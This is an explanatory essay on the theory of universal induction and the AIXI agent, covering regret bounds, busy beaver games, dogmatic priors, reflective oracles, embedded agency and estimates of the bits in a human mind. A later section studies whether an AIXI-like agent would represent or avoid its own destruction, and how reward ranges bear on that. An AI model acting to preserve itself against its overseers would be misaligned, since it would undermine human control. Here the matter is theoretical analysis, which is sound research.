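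Always following the expert with the best record doesn't work. Suppose expert A's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and expert B's are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A leads after the first round, so the player follows A in the second, and A loses. B then leads, so the player switches to B in the third, and B loses. As this pattern repeats, the player loses every round after the first, while each expert loses only about half the rounds.

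Hutter and Poland's remedy is to add noise to the records. Each expert *i* has a penalty *k*ᵢ for complexity, as in M. In round *t*, the player draws a random bonus for each expert, with an average of 1, and subtracts it from the penalty. The player multiplies the result by √*t*, adds the expert's past losses, and follows the expert with the lowest total. After T rounds,

$$\text{expected losses}\;\le\;\text{losses of expert } i+\sqrt{T}\,(k_i+2)$$

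for every expert *i*. With only "always 0" and "always 1" as experts, *k* is 0.69, so over 1,000 rounds the player expects at most 85 more mistakes than the better expert makes, or 585 in all. An opponent who knows the method can't prevent this, even after watching all the earlier guesses, provided that the player draws new bonuses each round and the opponent must choose the bit before seeing them.

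The guarantee is weaker than the one for log loss, because the allowance grows with √T, whereas M's regret has a fixed limit. No method of guessing can avoid this growth. If the bits come from a fair coin, every player makes 500 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds. But heads and tails rarely come out exactly even, so whichever of "always heads" and "always tails" does better in a given run makes only about 487 on average. This gap also grows with √T. The regret *per round* still shrinks towards zero, and for an expert with a 20-bit program it is at most 0.016 after a million rounds and 0.0016 after a hundred million. Hutter and Poland also describe a two-level version whose regret grows roughly as √(T*k*), which is better for experts with long programs.

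Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, use all the programs of a universal Turing machine as experts. Their player learns only the loss of the expert it follows, so it sometimes has to try others at random. Without any assumptions about the world, its average loss in the long run is no worse than that of any computable expert, including Anna if her way of guessing is computable.

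But the guaranteed average regret shrinks slowly, as *t*^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter can improve the exponent to almost −1/3, but only by increasing a start-up penalty that is already enormous. This penalty is a power of 1/*w*, where *w* is the expert's initial weight, and a strategy with a 500-bit program has a weight of 2^(−500). Poland and Hutter concede that such bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small groups of experts.

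Predicting with M and guessing the likelier bit can fail badly in an uncomputable world. Randomising the guesses can fix this while keeping a guarantee against every computable rival. AIXI doesn't include this fix because it takes the action with the highest expected reward, and randomising never increases expected reward under a fixed mixture.

### The busy beaver game

Asked for a natural example, Dai gave a game in which nobody studies M. Its sequence is BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, with the number of states doubling each time. If BB counts steps, the first three runs are 1, 6 and 107 ones long, so the first three zeros come in rounds 2, 9 and 117. The next run has length BB(8), which nobody knows.

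He had used this sequence in 2008, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence*. He complained then that after enough ones, M gives the next zero too low a probability. According to one comment in that exchange, a mathematician who recognised the sequence wouldn't act like a Bayesian. If the next symbol turned out to be a 1, they would conclude that the next busy beaver number was bigger than expected, without doubting their theory.

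This doesn't improve the mathematician's log loss. One program in M's class contains the roughly 81-bit table of the longest-running eight-state machine and uses it to print the sequence up to the end of the fourth run, so M's loss up to that point is at most 81 bits plus a constant. A mathematician who gave the zero a probability of about one in *j* after *j* ones would lose more than log₂ BB(8) bits, a number far too long to write out.

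In 2009, Dai turned the sequence into a betting game based on the opposite mistake. In each round, the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever the bit is. So it makes sense to bet on 0 only if the probability that the bit is 0 is above 2^(−100).

Suppose Anna knows how the sequence works. She can calculate where the first three zeros fall and bet on 0 there, and after that she always bets on 1. If she instead kept betting on 0 until the next zero came, she would gain one payoff of 1 but give up BB(8)/2^100, which she can be sure is vastly more even without knowing BB(8).

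In the long run, no computable strategy does better than always betting on 1. To profit between two late zeros, a strategy would have to guess when the second one comes within about 2^100 attempts. The length of the run of 1s between them could then be computed from the strategy's program, the earlier runs and the number of the successful attempt, and that number takes only about 100 bits to write down. But late runs have no description that short, even given the earlier runs.

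According to Dai, a player using M would waste bets. Just after a zero, M gives most of its probability to more ones, but some programs in the mixture predict the next zero by a simple rule, such as "when this run is twice as long as the last". He estimates that if a rule takes fewer than 100 extra bits to state, M gives it a probability above 2^(−100), so the player bets on 0 in the round the rule predicts. All these bets lose once the runs are too complex for such rules to predict.

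There are fewer than 2^100 recipes shorter than 100 bits, and each wasted bet loses 2^(−100) of a unit, so the player loses less than about one unit between two zeros. For a lower estimate, suppose that 30 bits are enough to say "a zero after *j* more ones", apart from *j* itself. That leaves 69 bits for *j*, so the player wastes about 2^69 bets and loses half a billionth of a unit in total.

If this happened after every zero, the total loss would grow without limit, though it would take about two billion zeros to lose one unit. The loss per round would still approach zero, because the runs grow faster than any computable function. Dai anticipated the objection that the losses would become too rare to matter, and proposed a sequence whose runs grow more slowly. Each run's length is the smallest that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier runs, so it is at most about 2^101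 longer than the run before.

I don't think this establishes an unlimited loss. Dai treats the complexity of the past as "sunk", so that M's probability for a recipe depends only on how many bits the recipe adds. But after a million ones, "now a zero" is a very short addition to the past, yet M's probability for a zero keeps falling towards 0 as the run of ones gets longer, because a program that prints its first zero at that point has to specify the point.

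In the same way, a program that gets the first *n* runs right and then switches to a simple recipe needs K(*n*) bits to specify when to switch, and K(*n*) exceeds 100 for all but finitely many *n*. Other programs read in the length of each run as they need it and never specify an end. If these programs hold most of the mixture's weight, M's probability for the simple recipes will fall, and the wasted bets will eventually stop. Dominance doesn't rule this out, because the lower bound it puts on each recipe's probability eventually falls below 2^(−100). The argument from the adversarial sequence has no such gap, and it is enough to prove that a good forecaster can be a poor guesser.

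### Is the game fair to AIXI?

When Dai brought up the betting game again on LessWrong in 2010, one participant objected that Anna has privileged knowledge, because she knows that the sequence consists of busy beaver numbers, whereas AIXI has to start from nothing. The reply, which is correct, was that AIXI is supposed to keep up with every computable agent, however much that agent knows. Anna's knowledge isn't essential anyway, since "always bet on 1" is a very short program, and somebody who followed it out of habit would earn almost as much as she does.

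The participant's better objection was that the case is improbable. Someone who sees long runs of ones might take them for busy beaver numbers when the next zero actually comes at an ordinary place. A rule that helps in Dai's world would then hurt in the many worlds that look similar. Dai suggested modifying AIXI to give some weight to busy beaver numbers whenever no short computable rule explains a series of growing numbers. He first wrote that this would "surely" be an improvement across all possible uncomputable universes, then withdrew the word.

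Explaining how a person could justifiably conclude that a sequence consists of busy beaver numbers is much the same problem as explaining how they could recognise a halting oracle. But the regret bound for prediction holds on every sequence, however improbable, and defenders of AIXI who appeal to likely worlds give up claiming an equally general guarantee for decisions.

### Probabilities that nobody can compute

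Another of Dai's arguments concerns what counts as a forecast. Suppose Anna believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100). A correct guess of 0 pays BB(101), and guessing 1 pays at most 1. She can't calculate BB(100) or BB(101), but BB(101) is greater because adding a state to a machine can always make it run longer. The expected value of guessing 0, BB(101)/BB(100), is therefore more than 1, so she should guess 0.

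A person may be able to prove that option A has a higher expected value than option B without being able to compute either value. Dai concluded that a computable person needn't be limited to computable probabilities, and could therefore make better decisions than an agent that uses M. Demski described beliefs that involve uncomputable probabilities as *incompletely specified* probability distributions, because a given logic can prove only some facts about them.

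The number 1/BB(100) doesn't put Anna outside M's class, because it is a fixed fraction that a program can compute by running the right 100-state machine. That machine's table takes about 1,730 bits. Dai later switched to BB(2^100), for which the table would take about 10³² bits. A person can write "BB(2^100)" in a few symbols, but any program that outputs the number is extremely long.

Dai claimed that this also allows better *predictions*. Suppose the data are the binary digits of BB(2^100). Anna writes "the probability that the *i*th bit is 1 equals the *i*th digit of BB(2^100)". If we accept that as a forecast, her log loss is zero, while M can be expected to lose about one bit per digit for longer than anyone could live. Dai saw no reason to forbid such forecasts.

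One reason is that she can't use this formula to bet on the next digit, because she doesn't know whether her own forecast favours 0 or 1. Only someone who already has the digits can turn her formula into a number, and by then the event has happened. The premise that H is computable already rules such formulas out. A formula can still be useful when it supports a proof about which option is better, as with BB(101) and BB(100), so the argument is stronger for decisions than for predictions.

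Yudkowsky came to roughly this view in the 2010 discussion. He granted that an agent that represented the world in logic rather than as programs might make better decisions in a world with uncomputable physics, though not better predictions of what it would observe. He added that the agent's goals must also refer to that logical picture of the world. AIXI doesn't meet this condition because its reward is a number it observes. In Leike and Hutter's version, that number is always between 0 and 1, so AIXI can't receive a reward of BB(101).

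Dai still thought that written formulas should count as predictions. Another participant doubted that a theory of decision-making should start from predictions, and Dai agreed. He also admitted that he had no theory of mathematical uncertainty for cases where a person can't prove which option is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that, like people, would also accept changes that were only likely to be improvements, but he didn't know how to build one.

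### AIXI learns only about what it tries

So far, the players' choices haven't affected what they observe. Usually they do, and this creates a problem for AIXI even in a simple, computable world.

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.1 every time, and the right one gives 1. Anna tries both on the first morning and uses the right lever from then on. AIXI's mixture may well include her belief that the right lever is worth trying. But a predictor's weight in the mixture rises only when it predicts an observation better than other predictors do. As long as AIXI pulls only the left lever, it observes only rewards of 0.1. A program that predicts a reward of 1 from the right lever does just as well on these observations as one that predicts 0, so neither gains weight relative to the other.

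The regret bound holds throughout because it covers only what AIXI observes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

They turn this into a prior that can freeze AIXI into almost any behaviour. Take a computable policy π, which is a rule that chooses an action after every history, and an ordinary mixture ξ. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior is

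$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a legitimate universal mixture, since every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

Let π be "always pull the left lever", and let ε be 0.01.

1. While AIXI pulls the left lever, ν and ξ make identical forecasts. No observation can shift weight between them, so ν keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or 99%.
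2. If AIXI pulls the right lever, ν pays nothing from then on. The other 1% of the weight can contribute at most the maximum reward of 1, so the deviation is worth less than 0.01.
3. Following π is worth what ξ expects from the left lever, which comes to about 0.1 once AIXI has seen it pay.

So AIXI pulls the left lever forever, as long as it always expects at least 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call the prior that causes this the *dogmatic prior*, because the fear of "hell" keeps the agent following an arbitrary doctrine. AIXI gives up the doctrine only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

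Meanwhile, its forecasts of what it observes are exactly those of ξ, so scoring them by log loss would reveal no problem.

For any computable policy, some universal mixture gives AIXI almost the same expected reward as that policy in every environment. If Anna's way of acting is computable, one choice of universal machine makes AIXI do almost exactly as well as she does, while another makes it do no better than someone who does nothing. In prediction, changing the universal machine changes the regret bound by only a constant number of bits, but Leike and Hutter's result rules out a comparable guarantee for AIXI's rewards.

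Their *indifference prior* makes AIXI's choices meaningless in a different way. Suppose AIXI cares about only the first *m* steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The universal machine reads *m* random bits at the start of each program, and if the *t*th bit is 1, it flips the *t*th action before passing it to the rest of the program. When we average over the random bits, every series of actions gives the same probabilities of observations. AIXI therefore calculates that all policies are equally good, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

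A more natural machine would make this problem less severe but would not remove it. The machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors are arguably ones nobody would choose. Every program for the machine behind the indifference prior is longer than *m* bits, and the dogmatic prior gives nearly all of its weight to one strange environment. With a more natural machine, the environment that punishes the right lever would have a tiny weight, as would one that rewards it generously. However, Leike and Hutter say that no universal prior makes AIXI explore enough, and they cite Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI fails to become optimal in the long run in some computable environments.

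### More exploration can also be fatal

Leike and Hutter mention three kinds of remedy: making AIXI try actions at random, giving it an extra reward for learning, and making it optimistic about untested actions. Any of these would get AIXI to pull the right lever.

Poland and Hutter describe a world where an agent can pray or curse at each step. It stays in heaven as long as it prays, but a single curse sends it to hell forever. An agent that explores without knowing this will eventually curse, but one that never explores will do badly in a world where it has to find the right lever. No agent can do well in both worlds without some prior reason to expect one rather than the other. A parent's warning about dangers such as cliffs gives a person an advantage, but AIXI could use the same warning if it had received it.

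In this world, the player that treats all programs as experts can have small regret against an expert and still do worse than that expert would have done from the beginning. The guarantee on its regret covers only the history that actually occurs. Once the player has cursed, the expert who always prays is also judged on how it does in hell, so the player's regret against that expert stays small.

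Poland and Hutter reduce the problem by letting an expert act for longer and longer periods before judging it. This helps in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting is always better for a player in a single round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the opponent copies the player's previous move, "always defect" looks best when judged one round at a time, but "always cooperate" does better over a longer period because the opponent starts cooperating too.

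Poland and Hutter also compared their method with AIXI in simulations of "chicken", a game in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Against an opponent that gives in after a fixed number of consecutive defections, their method learned to keep defecting, however large that number was. AIXI didn't learn this when the number was large. But when the two methods played each other, AIXI learned faster and ended up defecting, while their method ended up cooperating. They took these results as a reason to doubt that any one balance between exploring and using what one already knows is best in every world.

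## What if the world contains AIXI, or the person can foresee its predictions?

When AIXI plays a game, its opponent is part of its environment. If the opponent is a second AIXI, no program describes that environment, because the program would have to compute the second AIXI's actions, which are uncomputable.

AIXI's mixture also contains environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, but an environment containing a second AIXI still isn't among them. The second AIXI always makes some move, so that move has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. A program that approached these probabilities from below could run until one passed 1/2 and then output the corresponding move. It would then be computing AIXI's actions, which no program can do.

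So AIXI isn't part of any of its own hypotheses, although M, which only forecasts, belongs to its own class. (Some particular AIXIs are easy to describe. A one-line program can imitate an AIXI that pulls the left lever forever. A world falls outside the class only if it puts AIXI in enough different situations and its choices affect what the observer sees.)

Anna seems to have no trouble thinking about a world that contains AIXI, or even one that contains herself. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), this requires an agent to use models that fit inside the world it is part of, and to reason about itself as just another physical system. Anna can do this because her thought "AIXI is in that box" leaves out nearly everything AIXI would calculate.

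For the same reason, the thought gives Anna no lasting advantage over M in prediction. The dominance proof holds for every sequence of observations, including one that a second AIXI helps to produce. So if Anna is computable, M's regret against her is still at most K(H) bits. She can't work out the second AIXI's next action just from knowing that it is in the box. She might reason that it will keep using a lever that gives high reward, but a program can forecast by that rule without having any concept of AIXI.

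Anna may always predict her own choices better than M does. Suppose that a chance event in her brain determines each morning whether she will have tea or coffee. Once it has happened, she is certain of her choice, but M can only assign each drink probability 1/2, so its regret relative to her grows by one bit every day. She has private information, so premise 2 fails. If her choice instead follows from her past observations by a computable rule, the program for H can compute her intention from the same history, and M's regret is again at most K(H).

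### Two players who model each other

Two AIXIs that meet have a harder problem, because neither is in the other's mixture. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever. They proved that the players learn to predict each other if each maximises expected reward and gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer called that positive probability a *grain of truth*.

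The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents come from the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Someone who expects such an opponent does best to cooperate until a defection seems close enough, and then defect first, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

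Larger classes usually have this problem because a player who responds optimally to a mixture of strategies needs more computing power than any strategy in it. If two players try to simulate each other, the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither simulation finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

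### How reflective oracles stop the regress

A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. It is asked whether a program, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some fraction *p*. It must answer yes if the program does, and no if the program outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − *p*. In the remaining cases, which are exact ties and some cases where the program might never output anything, it may give either answer or choose at random.

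A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. A definite yes would make it output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle said yes 60% of the time, the program would output 1 only 40% of the time, and the oracle would have to give a definite no. The oracle is consistent only if it says yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random because this is a tie.

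Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class that contains its own best responses:

1. They list all programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle.
2. They turn each program into a complete forecaster by asking whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, which narrows the probability down to any precision. If the program might never output anything, the oracle's answers share out the missing probability. Every forecaster's probabilities therefore sum to one, which Levin's class couldn't guarantee.
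3. They take a weighted mixture of all these forecasters. A program with the oracle can calculate this mixture, so the mixture is in the class too.
4. They use the oracle to choose actions. If two actions have expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 under the mixture, they build a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65, and ask whether this is above 1/2. The oracle says yes, so the agent takes the first action.

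If the two actions are equally good, the program in the last step outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random. Either action is then optimal, so the agent never has to establish that two values are equal, the requirement that makes exact AIXI harder to compute than M's forecasts. The agent that maximises expected reward under the mixture is therefore also in the class, and its environment can contain other agents like it.

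Leike and colleagues also show that one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their program numbers all the possible questions. At stage *k*, it looks for answers to the first *k* questions, each a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−*k*). It checks for contradictions by running the programs in those questions for *k* steps. If it can't extend its current answers without a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Each stage has finitely many options, and at least one series of answers can always be extended, so each answer eventually stops changing.

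A reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. A program with a halting oracle could calculate the limit-computable reflective oracle's answer about the program itself, then do the opposite without any randomness. The reflective oracle's answer would then be wrong, because there would be no tie to make either answer acceptable.

### What the grain of truth guarantees

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Anyone whose choices follow a pattern will lose to an opponent who notices it, so the only equilibrium in a single round is for both players to choose at random.

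Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who know the game and use the reflective mixture come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. If these players care almost entirely about the current round, they end up choosing nearly at random. Leike and colleagues had stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result applied, without proving it or constructing the class of strategies it needs. They also thought each player had to know that the others were Bayesian, but this is unnecessary.

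Earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar's theorem requires, roughly, that for every randomised strategy in the class there is also a deterministic one in it that only makes moves the randomised one is reasonably likely to make. The reflective class doesn't meet this condition, because it contains a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle for the move of the *t*th program on the list and plays the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore sometimes makes a move that this strategy never would.

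Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem applies to games whose rewards are changed by small random amounts, so that two actions almost never have exactly equal value and rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle can also influence the mixture enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies where the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either player could win every round by changing strategy, but a dogmatic prior can keep both of them from trying.

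*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. From time to time, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that use Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they initially don't know there are other players.

It is less clear whether people satisfy the conditions, because all the players have to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The comparison with Anna doesn't require a shared oracle. Whichever oracle we choose, the class contains every computable forecaster, so the reflective mixture's regret against her never exceeds a fixed limit, as with M. Unlike M, the mixture can also learn to predict other agents that use it.

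### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only what the environment will do. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) defines a variant, Self-AIXI, that also predicts its own future actions. It chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts. Their results assume that Self-AIXI's strategy belongs to the class of strategies it uses to predict itself, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class where this is true.

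In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory in which each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's own choices can then be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's move as fixed will defect, because defecting earns it 1 more whatever the copy does. But if the agent is 90% sure that the copy will make the same move, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of a match is above 3/4.

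Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a Solomonoff prior over universes always expects some similarity between itself and its environment. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of their universe needs to include the program only once. If they run unrelated programs of that length, the description needs about 1,000 more bits. Each possible unrelated partner therefore has far less prior weight than a copy, though there are so many of them that their combined weight is still considerable.

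Using one's own choices to predict another agent's improves predictions on average when the two agents resemble each other. Anna does this when she expects a colleague to bring an umbrella because she would bring one herself. This may help her early on, but her method is still computable, so her total lead over M can't exceed K(H) bits. AIXI can also learn that another agent matches its moves, because the programs in its mixture receive its current action as input. These programs would represent the copy as something that responds to AIXI, not as another AIXI. This difference in description needn't affect AIXI's predictions, but it can greatly affect its decisions, since an AIXI that has only ever defected may never find out that its copy would have cooperated.

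### Can AIXI represent its own destruction?

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. None of its hypotheses contains the machine that chooses its actions. If something like AIXI ran on a computer in our world, it might drop an anvil on that computer because it couldn't represent the computer as itself.

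However, AIXI can represent the end of its observations. In the discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, one reply points out that death can be represented by a program that stops printing observations. The missing probability in M's forecast is then AIXI's probability of dying.

The regret bound also covers the possibility that Anna will observe nothing more. M's missing probability is the weighted sum of the missing probabilities of all the predictors in the mixture. So if Anna gives this outcome a 10% chance, M (before any rescaling) gives it at least 2^(−K(H)) times that probability. Knowing that she is mortal therefore can't put her more than K(H) bits ahead of M.

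AIXI can still become overconfident about surviving. Two programs might make the same forecasts, except that one has a 10% chance of ending at each step and the other never ends. Surviving 100 steps shifts the odds towards the program that never ends by a factor of about 38,000, even if the danger was there all along. Anna's survival would mislead her in the same way if she had never heard of anyone dying. AIXI could also see other machines break, and it may still think that an action it has never tried would be fatal.

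Whether AIXI would avoid death depends partly on an arbitrary choice of reward range. In AIXI's formula, a program that stops before the last cycle contributes zero reward, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best if they lie between −1 and 0.

Wyeth accepts that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, but thinks a small modification might fix the resulting problems. People survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, and pain helped keep them from damaging themselves. When he announced *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), Wyeth wrote that he had looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as part of the world and hadn't found one. His investigation with Hutter produced both positive and negative results.

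Wyeth also responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that AIXI would discover that a physical computer determines its actions and conclude that its choices have no effect. Wyeth replies that AIXI's programs receive its actions as a free input, so "the arm moves as I choose" is always a shorter explanation than one that derives the arm's movements from physics. If somebody tampers with the arm, AIXI can learn that the arm doesn't always follow its choices.

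Another of Soares's examples is a mind reader who will make a deal only if AIXI runs a certain program internally. AIXI can't choose to do this, because its actions affect only the outside world. Wyeth compares this to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. People would mostly fail that test too, since they have little control over individual neurons. Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* uses AIXItl as the agent, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its programs. One could connect AIXItl's output to its own source code, but after the first change it would no longer be AIXItl. These cases are about what the agent can do, so they don't affect the bound on its forecasts.

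### Can Anna defy a prediction of her own choice?

In "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that nobody could reliably predict a person who was determined to prove them wrong. If the person has the same information and computing power as the predictor, they can repeat the predictor's calculation, learn the prediction, and do something else.

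David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in "Scriven on Human Unpredictability" (1966) that the predictor and the person may not both have time to finish their calculations, because how much each has to do depends on how much the other does. Suppose the predictor has to simulate every step of Anna's thinking, she has to simulate every step of the predictor's, and each needs one more step to use the result. If the predictor takes P steps and Anna takes A, the predictor needs P to be at least A + 1, while Anna needs A to be at least P + 1. These can't both be true, so only the one who can do more steps can finish.

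M's forecasts take unlimited calculation, so Anna can't work them out if she is computable. She could spend an hour each morning running an approximation to M, then choose the drink to which it gives the lower probability, so that its favoured prediction is always wrong. But a program can follow the same procedure, so M's mixture contains a forecaster that predicts all her choices correctly. If her drinks are the only observations and the program that reproduces them is K bits long, M's total loss never exceeds K bits. There are therefore at most K days on which she can choose a drink that M gave a probability of 1/2 or less, though K may be larger than the number of days in her life.

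Anna could do better if somebody showed her M's forecasts. Suppose a screen connected to a halting oracle shows her each morning which drink M assigns the higher probability, and she always chooses the other. If AIXI can't observe the screen, her choices are like Dai's sequence from 2009, and her lead over M grows without bound. But then the screen is a private source of information, so premise 2 fails.

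If AIXI also sees the screen, M can learn to predict Anna's choice from it, just as M can learn to predict one orb from the other. Anna can't tell in advance what the screen will show either, so she has no lasting advantage.

The screen's forecasts fail because they don't account for how Anna will react to them. Suppose we instead try to display a probability of tea that is still correct after she sees it. If the number is above 1/2, she has coffee, and if it is below 1/2, she has tea. Only 1/2 could be correct, and only if she then tosses a fair coin. This is also the reflective oracle's solution for the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer. If Anna always has tea when she sees 1/2, no number on the screen can be correct. Someone who knows her rule and what the screen shows can still predict her choice with certainty, as long as they don't tell her.

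## How much would catching up with a person cost, and could a real machine do it?

M's regret against a computable person is at most K(H) bits, the length of the shortest program that predicts as that person does. M would catch up within days if K(H) were a thousand bits, but the guarantee would be useless if K(H) were anywhere near the Bekenstein limit of 10⁴² bits. Nobody can compute K(H), but we can estimate how much information a person contains in several ways.

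### How long is the program for a person?

The crudest way to bound K(H) is to count connections in the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits for the strength of each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. They call this a vast overestimate, since it assumes that every combination of strengths makes a working brain. But a program for H would also have to specify which neurons each synapse connects. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a plain list of connections adds about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. If the wiring and strengths, together with some general rules for how neurons behave, determine a person's forecasts, then K(H) is at most about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

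Zheng and Meister get a much smaller number by estimating how much information could have got into the brain. Each of the genome's roughly 3 billion bases is one of four kinds, so the genome takes at most 6 × 10⁹ bits to write down. The rest has to come from experience. They find that people take in and use about 10 bits per second in all sorts of tasks. A fast typist manages 10 keystrokes a second at about one bit each, and a champion who memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes managed 4.9 bits per second. Somebody who learned at 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits.

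Our senses take in far more than that, about 10⁹ bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower rate covers only what makes a difference to a task, such as which key someone presses, and not slight changes in how hard they press it. The remaining input might still shape the brain unnoticed. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has proposed a convincing way for this to happen. In their example, raising kittens among vertical stripes rewired the kittens' visual cortex, but learning that lines lie within a range of 40 degrees rather than 180 takes only about 2 bits.

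The total of 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits for genome and experience is a reasonable estimate of K(H), but not an upper bound, because chance events during development also affect the brain, and neither the genome nor the senses record them.

One can also measure memory directly, and Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) arrived at about 10⁹ bits. According to Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and answered questions about it minutes or days later. Many of the experiments included a second group who had never seen the material, to show how many answers people could guess. Dividing the amount remembered by the study time gave close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Merkle thinks the lifetime total is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out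 skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer stressed another limit in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. A program for H also needs those capacities, because a list of memories can't make predictions by itself.

The figure for language alone is smaller still. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits, with a lower estimate of 0.8 million and an upper estimate of 41 million. Nearly all of the 12.5 million bits are for the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at 300 bits each. Syntax takes only about 700 bits.

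| What the figure covers | Bits | How it relates to K(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a language | 1.25 × 10⁷ | Estimate of one part |
| Everything an adult remembers | about 10⁹ | Estimate of one part |
| Genome, uncompressed | 6 × 10⁹ | Upper bound on one part |
| Genome plus 100 years at 10 bits per second | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | Estimate of the whole |
| Strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Upper bound on one part |
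| Strengths and wiring of all synapses | 4 × 10¹⁵ | Upper bound on the whole, if nothing else about the brain matters |

### Shannon's guessing game

What these numbers mean for prediction depends on how well people predict. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess each character of an English text until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses. In one version he showed his subject 100 characters from each of 100 passages in a book and asked for the next one. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report his conclusion that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Somebody who gave the 26 letters and the space equal probabilities would lose 4.75 bits per character.

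A simple case shows how counts of guesses turn into bits. Suppose that the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%. We can turn the guesser into a predictor by giving probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to their first, second and third choices. This predictor loses 0.32 bits when the first choice is right and 3.32 bits otherwise, an average of 0.92 bits per character. That is Shannon's upper figure for this case, so his 1.3 bits for English is roughly the log loss of a predictor built from a person's guesses. (It is slightly flattering, because the probabilities come from the same passages that we use to score them.)

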